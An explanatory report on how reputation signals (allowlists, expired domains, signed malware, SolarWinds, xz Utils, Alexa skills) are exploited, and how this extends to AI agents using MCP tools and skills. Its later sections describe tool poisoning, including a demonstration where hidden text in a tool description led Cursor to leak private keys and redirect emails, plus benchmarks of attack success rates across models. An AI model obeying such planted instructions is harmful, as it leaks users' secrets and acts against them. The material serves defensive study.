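# Reputation-based trust and its exploitation in AI agent ecosystems

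## What does it mean to trust by reputation, and where do AI agents do it?

Reputation-based trust means relying on a person, program or service because of its past record, without examining the thing itself. Much of computer security works this way. Office networks let staff open a website that has run for ten years without complaint but block one registered yesterday, and a laptop installs an update because a well-known company signed it. Attackers have long borrowed, bought or faked such records to gain the trust that comes with them.

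The same records now guide AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools (programs that send mail, search files or make payments), often through many steps without a person checking each one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next, plans towards a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. At any of those steps, the agent can encounter software that its user has never heard of, and a record usually determines whether to rely on it.

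### Why anyone goes by a record

Inspecting everything takes too much work. To verify a mail program before using it, a person would have to read its code and the code of every library it loads, then start again after the next update. Let L be the damage the program would do if it were malicious, p the chance that it is, and c the effort of a full inspection that is sure to find the fault, measured in the same units as L. Inspecting is worthwhile only when p × L is greater than c. Most people put p very low for most software because of its record, meaning that many others have used it and nothing bad seems to have come of it. A false record is therefore useful to an attacker, because a victim whose estimate of p is low enough will not inspect the program.

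*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) treats reputation as a collective measure of trustworthiness based on ratings or referrals from members of a community. Personal experience usually counts for more than reputation, but people who have none must often rely on what others report. Online, people also lack the cues they use to judge trustworthiness in the physical world, so designers have to find substitutes, such as download counts.

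Jøsang distinguishes "reliability trust", the probability one party assigns to another doing what is needed, from "decision trust", the willingness to depend on that party in a given situation. Someone who refuses to climb down a worn old rope in a fire drill may well use it in a real fire, even though their opinion of the rope hasn't changed. A party's record can inform only the probability estimate. The decision also depends on what is at stake, so an agent that sensibly lets a little-known tool fetch the weather may be wrong to let it handle a payment.

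Trust also has a scope. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob with childcare and Bob trusts Eric with car repairs, but this gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with childcare. Even within one scope, trusting someone to recommend a good mechanic differs from trusting them to be one. A software directory recommends tools, and an honest directory can still recommend a bad one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an AI agent with a high overall reputation may still fall short of what a particular high-stakes task demands. It therefore proposes replacing the single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a particular context.

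### Identity, content and intention

A record can attach to an identity, such as a name, a web domain or a cryptographic key, or to a particular piece of content, such as an exact file or wording. People can also take it as evidence of a party's intentions, meaning what that party is going to do next. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a stranger wants to know about intentions, but most of the signals in use are evidence only of identity.

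Web certificates are the clearest case of verifying identity without vouching for behaviour. A certificate is a signed file that a browser uses to confirm that it has reached the domain it asked for. For a stricter kind, the extended validation certificate, the issuer also checks which legal entity controls the site. The *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) from the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, disclaim any assurance that the named company is honest, obeys the law or is safe to do business with. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a blockchain-based registry for agents, notes the same gap in decentralised identifiers, a newer web standard for identities that need no central issuer. These identifiers establish who somebody is but carry no record of behaviour.

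Checking a file's content takes more work than checking its name. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares ways of recognising an approved program. A filename is too weak on its own, because an infected or replaced file keeps its name and still runs. Combining the publisher's digital signature with a cryptographic hash generally gives the most accurate result. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and it changes if the file is altered. Every update therefore produces a new hash that somebody has to approve.

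A matching hash proves only that the file is the one somebody approved earlier, not that they checked it carefully. Provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who produced a piece of software and from what source, has a similar limit. *Generating provenance statements*, published by npm, a large public directory of JavaScript packages, explains that a provenance statement links a package to its source code and build instructions, which developers can then audit. The statement does not guarantee that the package is free of malicious code.

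Certificates and hashes cannot show what a party intends. Past conduct is evidence of intentions, but only while the same party controls the identity and still has the same reasons to behave. That conduct is no longer good evidence if someone steals or buys the account, or if the owner has a change of mind. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for software agents in buildings, points out that security work in that field examines whether an attacker has compromised an agent, but an uncompromised agent may still be incompetent or not worth relying on.

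Because records attach to identities, they become less reliable when identities are easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. For example, a seller might open fifty accounts and use them all to praise the same product. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets in which AI agents sell services, argues that where starting again costs little, losing a reputation need not be permanent, and reputation alone may then fail to keep anyone honest.

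### Four signals

An allowlist ("whitelist" in older documents) names the domains, programs or tools that a system permits; the system blocks everything else or checks it first. Sedgewick and colleagues explain that conventional antivirus software does the opposite, blocking known threats and allowing everything else. An allowlist can therefore be much better at stopping malware that nobody has seen before. An entry that uses a hash permits only one specific piece of content, whereas an entry that uses a filename or domain permits whatever content is currently under that name.

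Domain reputation is a judgement about an internet domain based on its age, history and past behaviour. Mail filters and web gateways use it for the many domains that aren't on any allowlist or blocklist. The judgement applies to the domain name, even though the domain can change owners and, on a large hosting service, thousands of unrelated people may publish under one well-regarded name.

A trusted vendor is a supplier whose software or service a customer accepts without fresh inspection because of who made it. The company's reputation extends to each product or service it releases, including new ones. Jøsang reports a similar effect from a 2001 study by Tadelis, in which a member of a reputable group inherits the group's standing before doing anything to earn it.

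Popularity and ratings include download counts, stars and written reviews. These look like evidence about content because users have presumably tried it, but a count normally belongs to a listing and carries over when the publisher replaces the content. Some users also relied on the existing count when they chose the item. Jøsang's rule that people should pass on only first-hand experience, which keeps opinions from being counted again as new evidence, has no equivalent in a download counter. A Sybil attack can inflate the count directly because it includes every account, regardless of who controls it.

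### One invoice, step by step

A designer might tell an AI assistant to email an invoice to a client. The assistant can write the message but needs a tool to send it.

Assistants commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. The application the designer uses is the host, and a program that offers tools to it is an MCP server. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, report over 10,000 active servers and 177,000 registered tools in early 2026. They also cite a study in which the share of tools able to change something in the outside world grew from 27% to 65% in fifteen months. Downloads of MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

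The search for a mail tool starts in a registry, a public directory or marketplace from which people or agents install tools, skills or packages. MCP has an official one, and Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes its role as deliberately narrow. Publishers must prove that they own the GitHub account or domain in their server's name. The registry holds descriptions and pointers to packages hosted elsewhere, but no code. It leaves scanning to the package directories that host the code and the marketplaces that build on its listings. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project described the entries as self-reported by publishers when it presented the registry.

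Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume minimal or no moderation. The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal material and servers that do not work, but they leave up servers with security vulnerabilities. A listing therefore establishes identity and little else. The maintainers leave scanning to parties on both sides of the registry, and each may assume that another has done it. They intend host applications to draw on marketplaces rather than the official registry, so the application's developer or a platform chooses the directory. Some platforms add their own conditions. Anthropic requires publishers in its directory to label each of their server's tools, indicating, for example, whether it only reads data or can also destroy it. It also requires remote servers that need a login to use certificates from recognised authorities.

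The designer (in a larger firm, an administrator) next chooses a server, probably by name, publisher, rating and download count. Anyone can publish a server, as Acharya and Gupta note. Names are weaker evidence than they look, because the current Model Context Protocol specification requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server, and two servers may also share a name. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) attributes the problem to the standard, which has no common way to tie a tool cryptographically to its provider when several servers are available at once. In the paper's example, a financial institution's assistant finds two payment tools with identical names, only one of them from the approved payment company. If the assistant matches on the tool's name and description alone, the registry's check on publishers doesn't help it choose between them.

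The designer might also install a skill, a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task such as numbering invoices or wording reminders. A skill raises the same questions about its publisher as a server does, but the whole purpose of installing a skill is to have the agent follow its text.

Once the server is in place, the model picks a tool by reading the designer's request alongside each tool description, the text in which a provider tells the agent what its tool does and how to use it. Providers who want their tools chosen therefore write the evidence for choosing them. A provider could also write a prompt injection, which is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Prompt injection in a tool's description or other metadata is usually called tool poisoning.

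The Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to treat a tool's behavioural labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is sound advice, but it depends on the choice of server, which the designer made by name and rating. The tools a server offers may also change after the designer has approved it. Chu's survey divides an agent's weak points into seven layers, and the layer for installed tools and packages rests on the assumption that they are benign.

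Sending the invoice also involves domains. The assistant may look up a billing address on the client's website, and the mail tool contacts its own provider. If the assistant runs under network restrictions, the developer or an administrator has drawn up an allowlist of domains, which the designer has probably never seen, and a filter may check the reputation of domains not on the list. These controls determine whether the connection goes ahead, but they don't evaluate the page that comes back, which the model also reads. Chu describes an intended order of authority in which the developer comes first, followed by the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and finally whatever the agent finds in its environment. Chu argues that most agents implicitly give that last category high trust, a failure the survey calls "principal trust inversion".

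An agent at the client's end may receive the invoice and ask for an order number or a different format. The assistant has never encountered that agent's vendor and cannot inspect its model. Agents can find one another through AgentCards, the profiles used by Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* observes that this protocol and MCP handle communication and leave trust unaddressed. How far the assistant goes along with the other agent's requests depends mostly on its own model, within any limits the developer has set. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes setting such limits by reputation, so that agents with little trust would face transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while highly trusted agents would work with minimal intervention. This ordinarily saves effort, but it also lets the owner of a dishonest agent use a good record to escape supervision.

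The designer may still be asked to approve the tool call. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show what they are about to send, but the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles, as Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) acknowledged for an earlier version. If an approval prompt appears, the designer sees a recipient, a message and an attachment, and can catch a wrong address. The prompt does not have to show who wrote the tool, whether it has changed since last week, or where else a copy of the invoice might go.

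## How were allowlists, domain reputation and trusted vendors abused before AI agents?

All the signals that guide the invoice assistant predate AI agents, as do the main ways of exploiting them. *Dismantling Smart App Control* (2024), from the security company Elastic, examines two Windows features that decide whether a program may run. SmartScreen checks files that came from the internet. Smart App Control, which arrived with Windows 11, looks up each program in a Microsoft cloud service when the program starts. If the service has no record of the program, Windows runs it only if it carries a valid signature from its publisher.

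Elastic classifies the ways of defeating such features. Signed malware is a harmful program with a valid signature. Reputation hijacking means misusing something that belongs to someone else and already has a good reputation. In reputation seeding, attackers introduce a harmless-looking program of their own, wait for it to gain a good reputation, and then exploit it. Reputation tampering means altering a trusted file without losing its reputation. Elastic applies these terms to Windows programs, but most also fit older abuses of websites, domains and software suppliers.

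### Allowlists

The largest study of how allowlists fail is about web pages. A page usually loads scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser, from several hosts. An attacker who finds a flaw in the page may be able to add their own script, an attack called cross-site scripting. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a web standard that lets a site give the browser an allowlist of hosts that scripts may come from. If the allowlist works, an attacker who finds a flaw still cannot run a script unless they control an approved host.

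Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, extracted Content Security Policies from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. They found policies on almost 1.7 million hosts, but only 26,011 were distinct. In their automated checks, 94.72% of the distinct policies gave no protection against cross-site scripting.

Allowlists explain only part of that figure. Most of the policies let any script written directly into the page run, which removes the protection regardless of which hosts are on the list. The researchers therefore looked separately at 2,437 stricter policies without such obvious faults. They could still defeat 51.05% of them, and 41.65% had at least one unsafe host on the allowlist. The 41.65% is the fairest measure of how often a carefully written list failed, but it is a minimum because the automated checks covered only some of the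 known kinds of unsafe content.

The approved hosts were ordinary services that nobody had broken into, but an attacker could misuse some of the material they carried, such as a popular code library. This material did not harm the host's own visitors, so the owner had no reason to remove it and may not have known that other sites' policies depended on its absence. This fits what Elastic calls reputation hijacking. Of the fifteen hosts that sites approved most often, fourteen carried such material, and Google itself owned several of the ten hosts behind the most failures.

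A single unsafe host is enough to defeat a policy, so longer lists did worse than shorter ones. If each host had a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a list of twelve would include at least one unsafe host about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). The median list in the study had twelve hosts, and Weichselbaum and colleagues defeated 94.8% of the policies of that length. Removing the unsafe material from the ten most damaging hosts would have helped very little, because attackers could still have used the remaining hosts to defeat 66% of all policies.

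The researchers concluded that sites should approve individual scripts instead of everything a host might serve. In their scheme, the site generates an unpredictable value each time it serves a page and attaches it to every script it means to include, and the browser refuses scripts without it. An approved script may still load others that inherit its approval. The team said at HITB (2017), a security conference, that it had since deployed the scheme in Gmail, Google Photos and other important Google products.

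### Domain reputation

Domain owners rent their names, usually for a year or more at a time. When the owner of a .com name lets it lapse, the registrar (the company that sold it) normally deletes it within 45 days. The owner then has 30 days to reclaim it at a higher price, and five days after that anyone can register it. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) calls the reputation that passes to the new owner with the name "residual trust".

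"Domain-Z: 28 Registrations Later" measured how often people abuse the trust that expired domains retain from their earlier use. It compared 179 million expired domains with public blocklists and records of malware activity from 2009 to 2015. It found 27,758 domains that appeared on a blocklist only after expiring and changing hands, 8.7% of all blocklisted domains in the data. Malware contacted 238,279 domains after someone had re-registered them, which the paper treats as an indicator of abuse, not proof. The blocklist cases increased quickly, from 784 between 2009 and 2012 to more than 9,000 in 2014 alone.

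These counts show that people who buy expired domains often misuse them. They are weaker evidence that the buyers wanted the old reputation, because an average of 692 days passed between expiry and blocklisting, and a criminal who needs many domains may take whatever is available. But more than 100 of the domains ranked among the web's 10,000 most popular sites on the day they were blocklisted, and a new owner would have had obvious uses for that many visitors.

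Someone who buys an expired domain can inherit its users' trust, as the case of debian-multimedia.org shows. The site offered extra audio and video software for Debian, a free operating system, and many users had set their computers to fetch updates from it. Debian's maintainers worried that the name implied official endorsement, so the site's owner agreed to move to a new one. The old name later expired, and somebody unknown to the Debian community registered it. The new owner could offer updates, including updates for core parts of the system, to every computer that still had the old address. Signing keys gave some protection, but users could ignore the warnings or might never have installed the right key. Lever and colleagues describe an opportunity for an attack but don't report one. Debian published a notice asking users to delete the old address by hand.

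Among roughly 40,000 Firefox plugins, the researchers also found 159 expired domains that anyone could have registered, some of them connected with plugins that had tens of thousands of installations. A domain can keep a bad reputation after it changes hands. In 2013, Facebook's spam filter blocked the website of a film called *Unstoppable* because someone had previously used its domain to send spam.

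Most people who maintain lists of good or bad domains never learn that a name has changed hands. Ownership records are expensive to obtain in bulk, so Lever and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Alembic, that looks for signs of a change of ownership in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. It compares the records from just before and just after a given date, and adds up scores for changes in the hosting addresses, the number of lookups and the domain's administrative details. The address score is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of addresses in the two periods. It is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if no address carried over. These changes can indicate a sale because a buyer will rarely reproduce the old hosting arrangements. A firm that moves to a new host could also score highly, so Alembic produces only a list of dates worth checking.

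In the first half of 2026, Infoblox, a company that sells domain security, saw buyers re-register more than 50,000 expired domains a day under generic top-level domains such as .com, nearly a fifth of all the registrations it observed there. An expired domain that was still on an allowlist contributed to ForcedLeak, a 2025 flaw in Salesforce's AI agents.

### Stolen and borrowed signatures

A digital signature extends a vendor's reputation to each new program it releases. The vendor obtains a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks identities, and uses a private key to sign a hash of each program. Windows shows the user the verified publisher's name, and antivirus products often skip signed files. An attacker can get the same treatment by stealing the key or by convincing the authority that they are someone else.

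Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), searched for such cases among files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products detected it and hardly any labelled it as merely unwanted. This left 189 correctly signed samples, which used 111 certificates. If a certificate had also signed harmless programs, they inferred that its owner was legitimate, since a criminal who obtained one by fraud would have little reason to sign anything harmless. On that basis, they judged that attackers had probably stolen 72 of the certificates. They attributed another 27 to careless identity checks by the issuing authorities, which had given 22 to people impersonating real companies or individuals and five to shell companies. Eight publishers confirmed that they owned certificates on the list, and five of them had not known about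 the abuse.

Authorities can revoke a certificate when they learn of abuse, but they had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. Kim and colleagues estimated that about 80% of abused certificates remain unrevoked more than five years after their first use on malware. Expiry doesn't solve the problem either, because a signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after the certificate expires. This lets people keep using old programs, but it also keeps the signatures on old malware valid.

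Revocation also has to take effect from a particular date. An early date invalidates harmless programs that the real publisher signed, while a late one leaves malware signed before it valid. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study, found that certificate authorities sometimes chose the wrong date, so signed malware remained valid after the revocation.

More recent figures are far larger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3,216,113 signed malicious Windows files and linked them to 43,286 certificates. "Malicious" here includes unwanted programs such as adware, and many of the signatures were invalid or came from sources that Windows doesn't trust, so the user would have seen a warning. Publicly trusted authorities had issued 23,252 of the certificates. The researchers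 could determine how only 602 of these were abused. Attackers had stolen the keys to 284 and obtained the other 318 under stolen or invented identities.

Certificate authorities had revoked 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware. Some abusers held several certificates under the same or slightly altered names, and Zhao and colleagues documented 315 cases of malware that escaped revocation this way. This is a form of whitewashing in which the abuser switches certificates instead of user accounts. Stricter identity checks have not stopped it. Elastic reports that attackers now routinely impersonate businesses to buy extended validation certificates, and that the group behind the SolarMarker malware has used more than 100 signing certificates.

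### A breached vendor and a patient contributor

The attackers who exploited SolarWinds in 2020 put a backdoor in Orion, the company's network-monitoring program, by breaking into the system that turns its source code into a finished product. They did not need to steal a certificate because, as the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online threats, pointed out, the altered file carried SolarWinds' own signature and came from its genuine update site. Customers who kept Orion up to date between March and June 2020, as security guidance recommends, installed the backdoor.

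SolarWinds notified roughly 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 had used an affected version, SecurityWeek reported. The company estimated that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 customers, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The US government counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek, and SolarWinds called the two estimates consistent. Fortune (2020) listed the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury among the victims. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

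Every identity check correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds, which had built, signed and delivered it. The company said that the attackers had left its source code repository unchanged, so a customer who could read the code there would have found nothing wrong. Each customer had good grounds for a low estimate of p, the chance in the earlier formula that the program was malicious. But they all relied on SolarWinds' record, so one breach made thousands of estimates wrong at once. Customers had to rely on the same record to trust the fix, which SolarWinds issued as another update.

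The attacker who compromised xz Utils was an insider the project had come to trust. xz Utils is a free tool for compressing files, included in most versions of Linux. For years it had depended largely on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, possibly part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new versions, and in February and March 2024 released two that contained a hidden backdoor. The backdoor could have let whoever held the right key into computers through SSH, a standard method of remote login.

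Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why logins on a test system had slowed slightly, and announced it on March 29, 2024. Linux distributors quickly returned to earlier versions. The affected releases had mostly reached test and fast-moving editions of Linux, not the stable ones that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

This is reputation seeding applied to a person instead of a program. The time and work it takes depend on what the people or systems granting trust require. Jia Tan put in more than two years of real work, but Elastic found that Smart App Control gave one of Elastic's test programs a good label after about two hours. Buying fake stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site, can take even less time.

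### An approved service that changes

A software update leaves a new file that someone could compare with the old one, but a provider can change a service that runs on its own computers without leaving users anything to compare. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues studied the consequences for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021). An Alexa skill is a voice application from an outside developer. Unlike the packages of instructions that AI agents install, it sends each request to a server, which the developer may control. The researchers gathered 90,194 distinct skills from seven national stores and submitted several of their own to test Amazon's review process.

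Amazon reviewed each Alexa skill before listing it, and again if the developer changed its settings or the phrases it responded to. Developers could change the code on the server without a new review. To test this, the researchers got a trip planner approved and then changed the server code so that the skill asked users for their phone numbers, which Amazon otherwise protects with a permission system. The skill remained approved. The researchers collected no data from users and reported their findings to Amazon.

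Amazon checked publishers inconsistently. It accepted Alexa skills from accounts that the researchers had registered as "Microsoft", "Samsung" and "Ring", but flagged one from "Philips". A skill's name didn't reliably identify it either. In the US store, 9,948 skills shared a spoken name with at least one other, and Alexa automatically picked one when a user said the name.

The researchers tested 50 pairs of skills that had the same name but different numbers of ratings, and Alexa strongly favoured the one with more ratings (an odds ratio of 16). The ratings may not have caused the choice, since a skill that Alexa picks also appears in the user's app, where it is easy to rate. When 12 volunteers rated a skill that Alexa had not picked, Alexa kept picking the other skill in the pair.

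Lentzsch and colleagues showed what a dishonest developer could do, but found no substantial malicious use of lookalike names in the stores. Amazon told Threatpost (2021) that it reviews skills before they go live, monitors them continually afterward, and blocks or quickly deactivates any offenders. Such monitoring can catch a change made after approval, but probably only after some users have encountered it. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study of a marketplace for agent skills, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) cite the Alexa research as an early example of a recurring pattern in which such marketplaces outgrow their means of establishing trust. They argue that agent skills inherit these weaknesses and add to them, because installing one can bring in executable files and have a lasting effect on how the agent behaves.

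### What reputation checks still stop

Elastic, which sells its own reputation service, calls reputation systems "a powerful layer for blocking commodity malware", meaning the mass-produced kind, and says they can greatly improve detection while raising few false alarms. This is plausible because a newly made malicious file has no record, and a criminal who has to buy a certificate or build a reputation for every batch will make less money.

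Elastic gives no figures for this, but the data in *Certified Malware* offer some support. Of about 70 million files that Symantec's software had flagged, only one in 67 carried a publisher's signature. A rule against unsigned programs would have stopped nearly all the rest. It would also have stopped a lot of legitimate software, because the same data include almost 20 million different unsigned files that users had installed, many of them presumably harmless. If every computer enforced such a rule, more criminals would also get signatures. Zhao and colleagues found four times as many malicious files signed with stolen keys or identities in 2017–2023 as in the seven years before.

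Attackers often got past these checks with genuine trust signals. Amazon had approved the trip planner, and SolarWinds had signed the update. A signal can become outdated when an owner lets a domain lapse or a developer rewrites the code behind an approved service. It can also be too broad, as when a site's operator wants one script from a host but approves everything the host serves. Checking again whenever something changes helps with outdated signals, but it would not have helped operators whose allowlists were too broad from the start and who needed to approve less.

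Neither remedy would have exposed Jia Tan. As far as anyone knows, the same contributor held the account throughout. The record of useful work was recent and specific to xz Utils. That record was good evidence of competence, but the project had little else to go on when judging intentions.

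## Why does a poisoned tool description or skill work on an agent?

An AI agent reads text from every provider whose tools it can use, and it may follow instructions in that text that its user never gave. An attacker may therefore need only a few sentences of plain English, whereas the attacker behind the xz Utils backdoor had to write working code and hide it from the project's other contributors.

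### How the text gets in

When an application connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and inputs, often with a short explanation of each input. The application puts all of this into the model's context, the text the model uses to choose its next action. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the protocol does not limit the content or length of descriptions. They examined OpenAI's API and eleven frameworks for building agents, and found that none deliberately screened descriptions for hidden instructions.

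*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's context into four parts, x = (h, u, S, R), where h is the developer's fixed instructions, u is the user's task, S is the set of tool descriptions and R is everything the tools have returned so far. The model M samples its next action a from a probability distribution that depends on the whole context, a ~ M(· | x). The provider of a single tool writes part of S and can therefore affect the agent's choices even on tasks unrelated to that tool.

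A model can't simply disregard instructions in tool descriptions, because honest descriptions are also meant to influence what it does. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, gives the example of a server that keeps shopping baskets. The server should state in the tool's description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can consider this before creating one. Similarly, an invoicing tool's description might reasonably tell the model to look up the client's tax number first. A malicious description could use the same kind of instruction to make the model look up something the provider has no business knowing, and the model has no reliable way to tell whose interests the instruction serves.

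### What Invariant Labs disclosed

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) described this attack and named it tool poisoning. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, who wrote it, connected the popular coding agent Cursor to a server they had built. The server's one tool was supposed to add two numbers, but its description also contained instructions that the user would not normally see. When asked for a sum, Cursor read private login keys and a settings file that often holds passwords for other services, then sent them to the server. Cursor had asked for confirmation before using the tool, but the dialog shortened the request and left out the stolen key.

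They then connected Cursor to two servers at once, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one that again offered only an addition tool. The malicious server's description included a false rule about the email tool. Cursor sent every message to the attackers' address, even when the user had named a different recipient, and showed this only in the technical details of the call.

The email experiment shows why a tool's own good reputation gives limited protection. The designer from the earlier example could choose a mail tool with an excellent reputation, and the agent could still send an invoice to a stranger because of a currency converter installed months before. The activity log would show only the trusted mail tool. As with the web allowlists, one bad entry can be enough, so each server the designer adds increases the risk.

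A company that develops security tools for agents ran these demonstrations on one product and gave no success rate. They did show that the attack was possible with software people were already using. In a separate post, *MCP tool poisoning* (2025), Beurer-Kellner argued that tool descriptions deserve the same scrutiny as untrusted code, since they influence the model's reasoning and users rarely see them.

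### Changes after approval

Some applications ask the user to approve a server when it is installed, but the user can judge the tools only as they are at that time. If the provider later rewrites a description, or the code behind it, the old approval may still apply. Invariant Labs called this kind of post-approval change a rug pull. The trip planner that began asking Alexa users for their phone numbers worked the same way, and the publisher of postmark-mcp, a mail tool for agents, did something similar in 2025.

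Under the current MCP specification, a server that supports change notices should send one to every subscribed application when its list of tools changes, but a dishonest provider can leave the feature out. An application that does receive a notice may not show it to the user.

How freely the provider can make changes also depends on where the server runs. *Why MCP security is different* explains that the operator of a remote server can change descriptions without the user doing anything. A server on the user's own computer changes only when the user installs an update, so someone can inspect the new version, though the article says few people do.

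### The confused deputy

A poisoned description could do little harm to an agent with few permissions. But an assistant that handles invoices needs access to the designer's files and email account, and the attacker can use both. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and somebody without that authority gets the program to misuse it.

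*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that use skills. The attacker does not need to break into an account or gain extra permissions, because the user has already given the agent the permissions the attack needs. If the designer's assistant opens a private file, the operating system allows it because an approved program is opening a file that the designer may read. The access check works correctly, but it has no information about whose instruction the assistant was following.

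The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy" for a narrower problem. The deputy is an MCP server that passes requests on to another company's service, and an attacker exploits it to obtain authorisation without the user's proper consent. Fixing that problem does not necessarily protect against poisoned descriptions.

### What the specification asks for

The first MCP specification, published in November 2024, warned that tools could run arbitrary code (Model Context Protocol, 2024). It required applications to get the user's consent before using a tool and said users should understand what the tool did. Its tool-safety principles did not warn about tool descriptions themselves.

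In a later version of the Model Context Protocol overview, the warning covers "descriptions of tool behavior" in general, including behavioural labels. An application can ignore a label, but a model can hardly use a tool properly without reading its description. Calling the description untrusted therefore doesn't settle how developers should handle it.

The specification recommends that applications show the user what they are about to send. In the Cursor experiment, a user who read the whole request might then have noticed the stolen key. But an application can show less and still follow the specification's compulsory rules.

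### Tests of poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 live MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. They placed the poisoned tool's description alongside the server's genuine ones and recorded which tool the model tried to call and with what inputs. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

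The test covered 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a detail of something the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, at 46.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the instruction, not because it recognised the instruction as malicious.

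More capable models were often more vulnerable. With reasoning turned on, the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang, Gao and colleagues think models that follow instructions better also follow malicious ones better. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) found the same pattern in a test that included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. It also suggests that agents scrutinize instructions from a familiar tool less than those from a new one. If so, a tool's familiarity can mislead the model as well as the person who installed it.

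Results from newer models do not fit that pattern. Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in each of twelve setups and, unlike MCPTox, let the tools run. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of trials overall. The rate was 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro but 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models in the study. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8 of 530 trials, and the model explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. The choice of framework mattered much less, with success rates between 23% and 26% in nine of the twelve setups. The vendors rejected all five reports that Shaikh and Montaruli sent them.

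Recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes correctly described the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

The 22.9% figure also combines outcomes of different severity. In about 65% of the successful attacks, the evidence was that the agent issued the attacker's tool call. In another 23%, the agent contacted the attacker's server. The researchers confirmed that a secret reached the server in only 12.1% of the successes, or about 2.8% of all trials. This is the study's best-supported figure, though it may undercount thefts because some scenarios may not have left such clear evidence.

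Birhan and colleagues obtained much higher rates. They ran 125 scenarios three times on each of nine models, changing only the model. The average attack success rate was 64.4%, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3, with GPT-5.5 at 67.5%. The scenarios covered far more than poisoned descriptions, including attacks in places the model could not observe, such as the network connection between the application and the server. One network attack succeeded against every model because it redirected the connection without involving the model.

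Even for attacks through servers and their tools, Birhan and colleagues reported a rate of 44.2% against Opus 4.7, while Shaikh and Montaruli reported 1.5% against Opus 4.8. The newer model may be more resistant, but the gap reflects differences between the tests at least as much. Birhan and colleagues counted some harmful server behaviour that no model could have seen, and they used another language model to judge 15 of their 25 types of attack. Comparing percentages across the two studies is therefore not a reliable way to choose a model.

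*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) also distinguishes attacks that a model can resist from those it cannot, for tools that agents use in a web browser. Of five attacks that relied on how a tool was described, three worked less often on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on older models, and two showed no change. Attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, so better models can solve only part of the problem.

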